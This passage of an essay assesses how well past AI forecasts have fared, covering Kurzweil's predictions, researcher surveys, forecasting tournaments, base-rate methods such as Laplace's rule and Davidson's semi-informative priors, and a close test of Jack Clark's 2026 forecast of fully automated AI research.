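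The audit has weaknesses. Its nine assessors came from two internet forums and were not a representative group, and the score depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The auditors counted this as two predictions, and a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* complained that the second was almost certain to be right. It is also unclear what a good score would be. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of only 3%, but a different judge chose and marked those predictions, so the scores are hard to compare.

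Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's forecasting method was better than his assessment of his own accuracy. He extended steady trends in computing, which mostly continued, and his results were respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead. His forecasts for 2019, from the same book, did worse. When 34 volunteers rated them, about half of the ratings were an outright "false".

### What the researchers' surveys show

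Surveys avoid some of these problems because everybody answers the same question. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that their median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. But as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out, only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Another 72 had attended a conference on AGI and tended to give earlier dates than the rest.

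Later surveys drew on people who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. The same question had produced 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so the date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference.

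Before that, the dates had not been moving steadily earlier. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave a date of 2060. The researchers also resurveyed some people who had answered the 2016 survey, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, because the group was small. The 2019 survey also found people becoming more optimistic about several near-term milestones.

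Nobody can yet say whether 2047 is right, but the answers depended on how the question was phrased. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance of success by certain years. Answers to the first version placed the 50% chance 17 years away, and answers to the second placed it 34 years away. A government that used a date from this survey would be relying partly on the choice of wording.

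The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and by 2023 some of these forecasts were old enough to check. Levermore (2023) took 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and judged that the researchers had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and ten were. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Levermore found that the researchers would have done worse if all their timelines had been 1.5 times as long, or shorter by the same factor.

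This result is decent but not brilliant. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored almost exactly as well, although nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure. Levermore also had to judge whether each task was feasible, and he rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which made them somewhat less accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* assesses the same kind of forecast more favorably. It counts six milestones that came later than the researchers expected and six that came earlier. It finds only one case in which they were 90% sure and wrong, their prediction that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

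The average combines errors in opposite directions. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a person within five and a half years, which was too soon. They also thought AI would not have an even chance of producing theorems fit for the best mathematics journals until 2066.

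### Too slow on mathematics

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for AI proving publishable theorems had moved up to about 2045. The forecast for solving long-standing open problems, such as the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2050. AI settled several long-standing conjectures in 2026, roughly two decades before either date.

Like McCarthy in 1983, Armstrong and Sotala in 2012 distinguished work that needs only effort and money from work that needs a new idea. They put famous mathematical problems in the second group, and the researchers of 2023 may have done the same. But companies could improve AI's mathematical ability across many problems at once by training it more.

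The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has the most careful evidence of this error. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. These include questions about renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as tests of AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions.

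Both groups greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The participants had also forecast scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given the scores that models reached a 7% to 20% chance, and specialists 21% to 44%. Scores on such tests tend to rise together, so these four surprises are weaker evidence than four unrelated ones would be. Even so, forecasters with excellent general records were badly wrong about AI within three years.

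Superforecasters often start from how rarely dramatic changes happen, then adjust for the case at hand. This works well for wars and elections but can mislead when a trend is already moving quickly, which may be why the specialists did somewhat better on the AI questions. Forecasters who concentrated on AI benchmarks could be bolder. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes people who expected AI to close most of the gap with the best human results on seven open-ended machine learning problems during 2025. Partway through the year, AI had passed the median human expert.

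### The record in 2026

The institute now surveys a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That was more optimistic than the 2023 survey, although help from AI is an easier condition to meet than a solution by AI alone. Nearly all the panel's forecasts still fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies.

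The panel's forecasts have since moved closer to the companies'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, found that both groups expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier. But the median expert still didn't expect AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2050, and the median superforecaster until 2047. Both dates leave out the possibility that such AI arrives after this century or never.

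One of the panel's questions had a more basic flaw. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critic's post, objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left sceptics without a suitable option. The question also asked people to predict their colleagues' opinions rather than estimate how likely each future was. The institute revised its report, according to an exchange under its *Introducing LEAP*.

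Predictions of how quickly AI will improve at forecasting can also be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. People and machines compete on the same questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a leading bot came 37th of 551 in the website's summer 2025 Cup and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. In September 2026 AI systems took the first two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

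Luck can decide a contest, so Metaculus also compares teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a match between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. On this measure, Cowen's prediction was right and Silver's was far too slow. But questions that resolve within months cannot show whether people or machines can forecast ten years ahead.

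The scenario *AI 2027* made many dated claims. Early in 2026, its writers graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had described, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Publishing the results was creditable, but they were grading their own work, and an early shortfall matters more in a scenario that depends on acceleration. During 2025, two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had moved their AGI forecasts to later dates. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), they moved them earlier again in 2026.

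The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes its latest dates as slightly earlier than the previous ones. It focuses on a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. This is more precise than "AGI", but no company is likely to face that choice, so someone will still have to estimate what the leading company would do.

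### Which forecasts have done better

Short-range forecasts of measurable tasks have the best record, as the 2016 survey shows. But a short range was not enough by itself, since the tournament's worst misses came within three years. The forecasters who did well on those questions tended to trust a trend that was already visible. Kurzweil's computing forecasts also succeeded by following a visible trend. *AI 2027* was right about the direction of progress in 2025 but too optimistic about its speed. Trends are most reliable when they measure the ability being forecast, so rising scores on mathematics problems were a good guide to progress in mathematics but a poor one to progress on household tasks such as laundry.

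Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have the worst record so far. The early ones were wrong, the later ones contradict each other, and rewording the question can move the dates by decades. AI forecasts have been both too early and too late, so adding twenty years to every one would not correct them. It would have improved the predictions AI's founders were making in 1960, but made the 2023 survey's forecasts for mathematics even worse.

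Almost none of this evidence concerns AI's effects on society. The questions with known answers are mostly about what a machine can do, and even a perfect record on those would not show that someone can predict unemployment or who will hold power. The institute's panel does cover social effects, but its forecasts for 2030 cannot be checked yet. Its median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by then, about four times the level when the panel answered. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) deals with the economy directly but is too recent to have much of a record.

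Kurzweil's book comes closest to a test. He predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would happen remotely. The technology was ready by then, but people preferred to meet in person, and both predictions came true only in 2020, because of a pandemic.

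## What do past failures tell us about a new prediction?

The failure of similar predictions since the 1950s is not a good reason to be confident that a new prediction of superintelligence is false. People who dismiss the new prediction often cite those failures, and their argument combines two claims, each with some truth in it. The first is that forecasters have said "soon" so often that hearing it again tells us little. The second is that superintelligence has not arrived in all this time, so it probably won't arrive in the next few years.

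Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a critic's very weak version of the argument, which is that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and AI will therefore be safe too. Alexander replies that people also worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol. He admits he used to like an argument with the same flaw. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. The example shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't make superintelligence more likely.

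A person who goes looking for failed predictions will find some whether failures are common or rare, so finding one is almost no evidence of how common they are. Systematic collections of AI forecasts are more useful, and they contain large errors in both directions.

### When "soon" carries no information

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years, then hears the head of an AI company say it is coming soon. How much the reader should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the statement is if superintelligence is that close than if it isn't.

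Suppose superintelligence is less than ten years away in 100 out of 1,000 situations like this one, and company heads say "soon" 90% of the time whether it is or not. They will be right 90 times and wrong 810 times, so 10% of their announcements will be correct. A reader who already put the chance at 10% has no reason to change that estimate, because the announcement is equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1).

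Now suppose company heads say "soon" with probability 0.9 when superintelligence is close and 0.6 when it is not. They will be right 90 times and wrong 540 times, so the reader should raise the estimate from 10% to about 14%. Silence should change the estimate more, lowering it to about 3%, because they would say nothing in 10 of the 100 situations where superintelligence is close and in 360 of the other 900.

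A long record of false alarms shows that forecasters often say superintelligence is coming "soon" when it is not. The record cannot show what they would say if it were, because that has not happened yet, but they would hardly say "soon" less often. The record can therefore push the likelihood ratio of a new prediction down towards 1, but it is hard to see how it could push it much lower. That would require forecasters to be *more* likely to say "soon" when superintelligence was far away. This is possible if companies close to success kept quiet while the others advertised, but someone would have to show that they behave this way. Without such evidence, a worthless forecast is a reason to ignore the forecaster and leave the estimated chance of superintelligence unchanged.

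Agreement among company heads should not impress a reader much, because they read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and compete for the same investors. By the earlier arithmetic, ten independent statements of "soon", each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the reader's 10% to more than 85%. But these statements are not independent, so once a reader has heard two or three of them, the tenth adds very little.

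### Choosing a base rate

A reader who ignores the forecasters still needs a starting estimate. One option is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a group of similar past cases, called a reference class. But superintelligence has never happened, so a simple count gives a chance of zero.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past N days. If every possible daily chance from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible at the outset, the answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AI, we count years of failure instead of sunrises. After n years without success, the chance that next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the chance that the following year fails too is (n + 2)/(n + 3). Multiplying the first k fractions in this series gives (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) as the chance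 of k more years of failure, so the chance of success within k years is k/(n + k + 1).

For the ten years from 2026, this gives a probability of about 5% if the count starts in 1833, when Etzler published his book. It gives 12% if the count starts in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and 40% if it starts in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest and started the present boom.

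The answer changes eightfold depending on the starting date, and the rule gives no way to choose the right one. Etzler's machines had nothing to do with thinking, so the 113 years before the invention of the electronic computer seem irrelevant. But starting in 2012 assumes that neural networks are the method that will work, which is much of what needs proving. This is the reference-class problem: an event belongs to many classes, and its estimated probability depends on which one we use.

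The choice of time unit can also change the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next ten years at 33% if we count a single decade, and at 48% if we count ten separate years. They suggest the formula t/(T + t) instead, where T is how long we have waited and t is how far ahead we are looking. It gives 50% whatever the unit. Using this formula changes the AI estimates only slightly, but Sevilla and Erdil warn that such rules do badly when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have not been watching for long. Their warning applies most strongly to the 40% figure.

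Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, identifies a more serious fault. Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. (By AGI, Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.) Even Herbert Simon was less optimistic. Davidson therefore starts with a much lower chance of success in the first year, preferably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

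Davidson got this range from several reference classes. One is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, and 75 years after AI's founding as a field in 1956 is 2031. Another is technologies that transformed work and society, which are much rarer. He calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and says that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

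If the chance of achieving AGI in the first year of trying was 1 in 300, the starting date hardly matters. The chance of achieving it in the ten years from 2026 is about 2% counting from 1833, 2.6% from 1956 and 3.1% from 2012. Past failures hardly matter either. Seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because anyone who started with odds that low would have expected those years to pass without it. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next decade must therefore have thought from the beginning that it would take centuries, or must have evidence other than the past failures.

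Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count, since more people now work on AI in a year than did in the whole of the 1960s, and they have far more computing power. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in research effort, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. Combining the methods, he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

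All these figures leave out what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had lived in isolation since 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He recognised that some people consider the missing evidence about progress the most important. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Today it probably makes them too low, because the isolated person would not know that AI has proved important new theorems and can finish many research tasks unaided.

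We can add this evidence using the likelihood ratio. Suppose that the progress of the past three years is five times as probable if superintelligence is less than ten years away as it is if superintelligence is further off. This figure is invented, and people would argue about it. The three Laplace estimates of 5%, 12% and 40% then become 20%, 41% and 77%. The starting date still makes a big difference, but even the lowest estimate is now too high to justify ignoring the possibility.

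A new prediction of catastrophe can be compared with earlier ones. Palladium's essay on technological doom lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things that people expected to destroy civilisation. None of them has, which is some reason for calm. But anyone who checks past predictions that everyone will die will find that they all failed, because nobody would be left to check if one had come true. A failed prediction of doom may also be right about something important. After the First World War, some writers said that the bombing of cities would end civilisation, and cities were later bombed, though civilisation survived.

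### Does it matter whom a prediction serves?

A forecast of superintelligence may help a company raise money or a government win votes for an arms race, and still be true. Judging a belief only by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Nazi Germany had an early public ban on smoking, and its scientists were among the first to link smoking with cancer. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), by the philosopher Maarten Boudry on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes how the tobacco industry brought up this history when democracies later considered bans of their own, although smoking causes cancer no matter who discovered it.

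Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a bad origin rarely shows that a belief is false. It does so only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning wrong much more often than right. Most bad sources are merely unreliable. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time, so learning that a friend consulted one gives you no evidence either way about the answer. Wishful thinking and sales talk are usually unreliable in the same way, so a sales pitch for AGI by 2030 does not make AGI by 2030 less likely.

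Boudry thinks philosophers take this too far. He argues that the origin of a belief is irrelevant only if we have solid independent evidence for it, as we do for the belief that smoking causes cancer. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and we then learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, we rightly stop taking the claim seriously. The CIA might still be listening, but his word was our only reason to think so. This is the best argument for paying attention to who profits from a prediction. When an executive says that superintelligence is two years away, based on results nobody else has seen, listeners have only the executive's word, and a financial interest is a good reason to discount it.

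Klement points out that people often argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it. One can answer this argument by giving a better explanation of why they hold it. For example, if someone says that AGI must be near because nearly everyone at the leading companies thinks so, it is fair to reply that people who think so are more likely to apply for jobs there.

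But when we discount testimony, we should return to the estimate we had before hearing it, not to zero. If an executive would profit from saying "soon" whether or not it was true, the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio can be much higher when the speaker loses by saying it. Suppose a person would make a damaging admission with probability 0.5 if it were true and only 0.05 if it were false. Hearing it should raise a 10% estimate to more than 50%. A speaker's interests therefore matter a great deal when we decide whom to believe, but much less when we can check the evidence ourselves.

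### Barbrook's scepticism in 2004

Richard Barbrook's history of IBM's World's Fair pavilion led him to argue both from AI's past failures and from the interests it served, and enough time has passed to judge those arguments. In 2004 he wrote that machines were still incapable of "thinking" and that people who used computers knew very well how dumb the machines were. He thought repeated failure should have discredited the dream of artificial intelligence for good, and he called for "deep scepticism" about its latest versions. He argued that the dream survived because it was a "great cover story" for new military technology and disguised what computers were doing to people's jobs.

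In 2004, ignoring the enthusiasts was sound advice about the next few years, and anyone who followed it missed very little over the following decade. Counting from 1956, Laplace's rule would have given about a 17% chance of human-level AI by 2014, and Davidson's lower starting point would have given less than 3%.

Barbrook's view has failed as a claim about what computers could ever do. He expected AI to remain a fantasy, but much of it is now sold as products. Machines that write software and prove theorems mathematicians had sought for decades are not dumb in the sense he meant. He would still be right that nobody has built a superintelligence, and nobody has shown that the "sentient" machines he often wrote about exist.

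Barbrook may well have been right about the interests, but neither they nor the earlier failures were evidence about the method that would eventually work. He relied on people's everyday experience of computers, which is poor evidence of what computers will be like in twenty years. Hubert Dreyfus, despite his mistakes, had named specific obstacles, such as ambiguity in language, so his readers could notice when machines began to overcome them. Because Barbrook named no obstacles, his readers had no way to tell when they should stop being sceptical.

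Barbrook's mistake shows that one argument from past failure was too strong, but neither it nor Rutherford's mistake proves that superintelligence is near.

### Eight questions for a new prediction

Armstrong and colleagues suggest judging AI predictions by first picking out a claim that could turn out false, then exposing the assumptions behind it. The following questions build on that approach.

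1. What exactly would the machine be able to do? People who disagree with the speaker should be able to apply the test and get the same result.
2. By what date, and with what probability? "Soon" and "possible" cannot fail.
3. How would it happen? A good answer says what stopped earlier attempts and why it would not stop this one.
4. Does the date come from a model or from intuition? Others can examine a model's assumptions and change them. Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether the pattern would have survived a slightly different history. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, predicted an AI revolution from the timing of earlier ones in farming and industry, but a Europe without much coal might have industrialised far later. Moore's law does better on this test.
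5. How have the speaker's earlier predictions fared? A fair record includes the successes and covers the same sort of question. Even then it is only a guide.
6. What does the speaker gain from being believed now, before anyone can check?
7. Do people with opposite interests agree? Ten rivals selling the same product count for less than one person whom the prediction would hurt.
8. What steps lie between the capability and the social change? Each needs its own evidence and its own date.

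The order of the questions matters because a prediction that fails the first two is not worth examining further. The questions about the speaker matter most when outsiders cannot check the reasons given for the prediction.

Sam Altman told a summit in India in February 2026 that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. He also said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside. The first statement leaves "early versions" undefined. The second has a date, but nobody knows how to measure intellectual capacity. The day before, his company had announced a partnership with the Tata Group to build data centres in India. The partnership doesn't make him wrong, but neither statement is specific enough to check without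 relying on him.

### Testing a prediction from 2026

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that AI research and development would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his estimate for 2027 as 30%.

Clark's definition, a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", is good but incomplete. Both "plausibly" and "successor" leave room for argument. Clark expected that a small model might train its replacement within a year or two, well before the most advanced models could do the same, and an admirer might count that as success. He gave Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) a stricter version, in which a person could tell the system to make a better version of itself and it would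 do so entirely on its own. A referee could use that version if it also required the system to be among the best of its time.

The date is clear, and the probability is clear except for the "or more". One miss would not refute a 60% forecast, since such forecasts should fail about 40% of the time.

Clark thinks most AI research is engineering. People take a system that works, give it more data and computing power, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Agents can already do much of this, and they can direct other agents. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he argues that it may be able to improve itself without them, though more slowly. The weak point of his prediction is the phrase "no human involvement". If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twenty times faster, but the prediction would still be false.

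The 60% is a judgement guided by trends. Clark reports that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test of real programming problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers, the best score rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. These results show rapid progress, but no formula turns them into 60%, and someone could accept them all and still estimate 30% or 85%.

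In the test closest to Clark's claim, agents try to improve small language models through further training. The best agents scored between 25% and 28% in the spring, against 51% for the versions that human researchers had made. Clark presents this as impressive, and it is, but the agents were still far behind the researchers, even on models much smaller than the ones that matter for his claim.

Evidence since May is mixed. In May Clark saw only preliminary signs that AI could be creative. One was a Google model that had solved 13 of about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, including one whose solution the mathematicians involved found interesting. He had two doubts. Mathematics and computer science may be unusually well suited to AI, and AI had shown no more impressive insight in the ten years since Move 37, a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo. The major proofs that followed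 are in those same two fields, so they don't resolve the first doubt, but they largely answer the second. In October, however, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the company's real four-to-eight-hour research tasks, although METR's measure had suggested months earlier that AI could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. The two measures use different tasks and models, but the gap suggests that benchmarks make full automation look closer than it is.

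A scored list of Clark's own forecasts would be the best measure of his record, and his company's record is a rough substitute. Dario Amodei's prediction about AI writing code came true later and more narrowly than he said, but he was right about the direction. That is a reason to take Clark's forecast seriously and to suspect that its date is a little early.

Clark benefits if people believe him. Axios called the research agenda that Anthropic published that week "a positioning play", because the company has built its brand on being the responsible AI laboratory. The agenda also proposed a "fire drill" in which company heads, boards and governments would rehearse their response to an intelligence explosion. That suggests some real concern, though a drill would take little effort. Clark's motives matter less than Altman's because Clark relied mainly on public data that anyone can check.

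The prediction has limited support from people with opposite interests. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it is a rival with the same reasons for optimism. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up counts for more, since METR does not sell models. But in February, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Yann LeCun in questioning whether current designs can reach AGI. Hassabis's doubts are more telling because his company, unlike LeCun's new one, does not benefit from them. AGI is a broader goal than automated AI research, though, and could be far off even if automated AI research were close.

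Clark himself is most cautious about the steps to social change. An AI that can train a successor might produce one only slightly better, and the largest training runs would still need chips, power and money. He also expects parts of the economy to become bottlenecks, especially where fast software meets slow physical processes. His example is medicine, where institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates. If an AI designed a hundred promising drugs in a week, doctors would still have to give them to patients and wait for the results. A health minister who accepted Clark's date for automated research would therefore need a separate forecast for hospitals.
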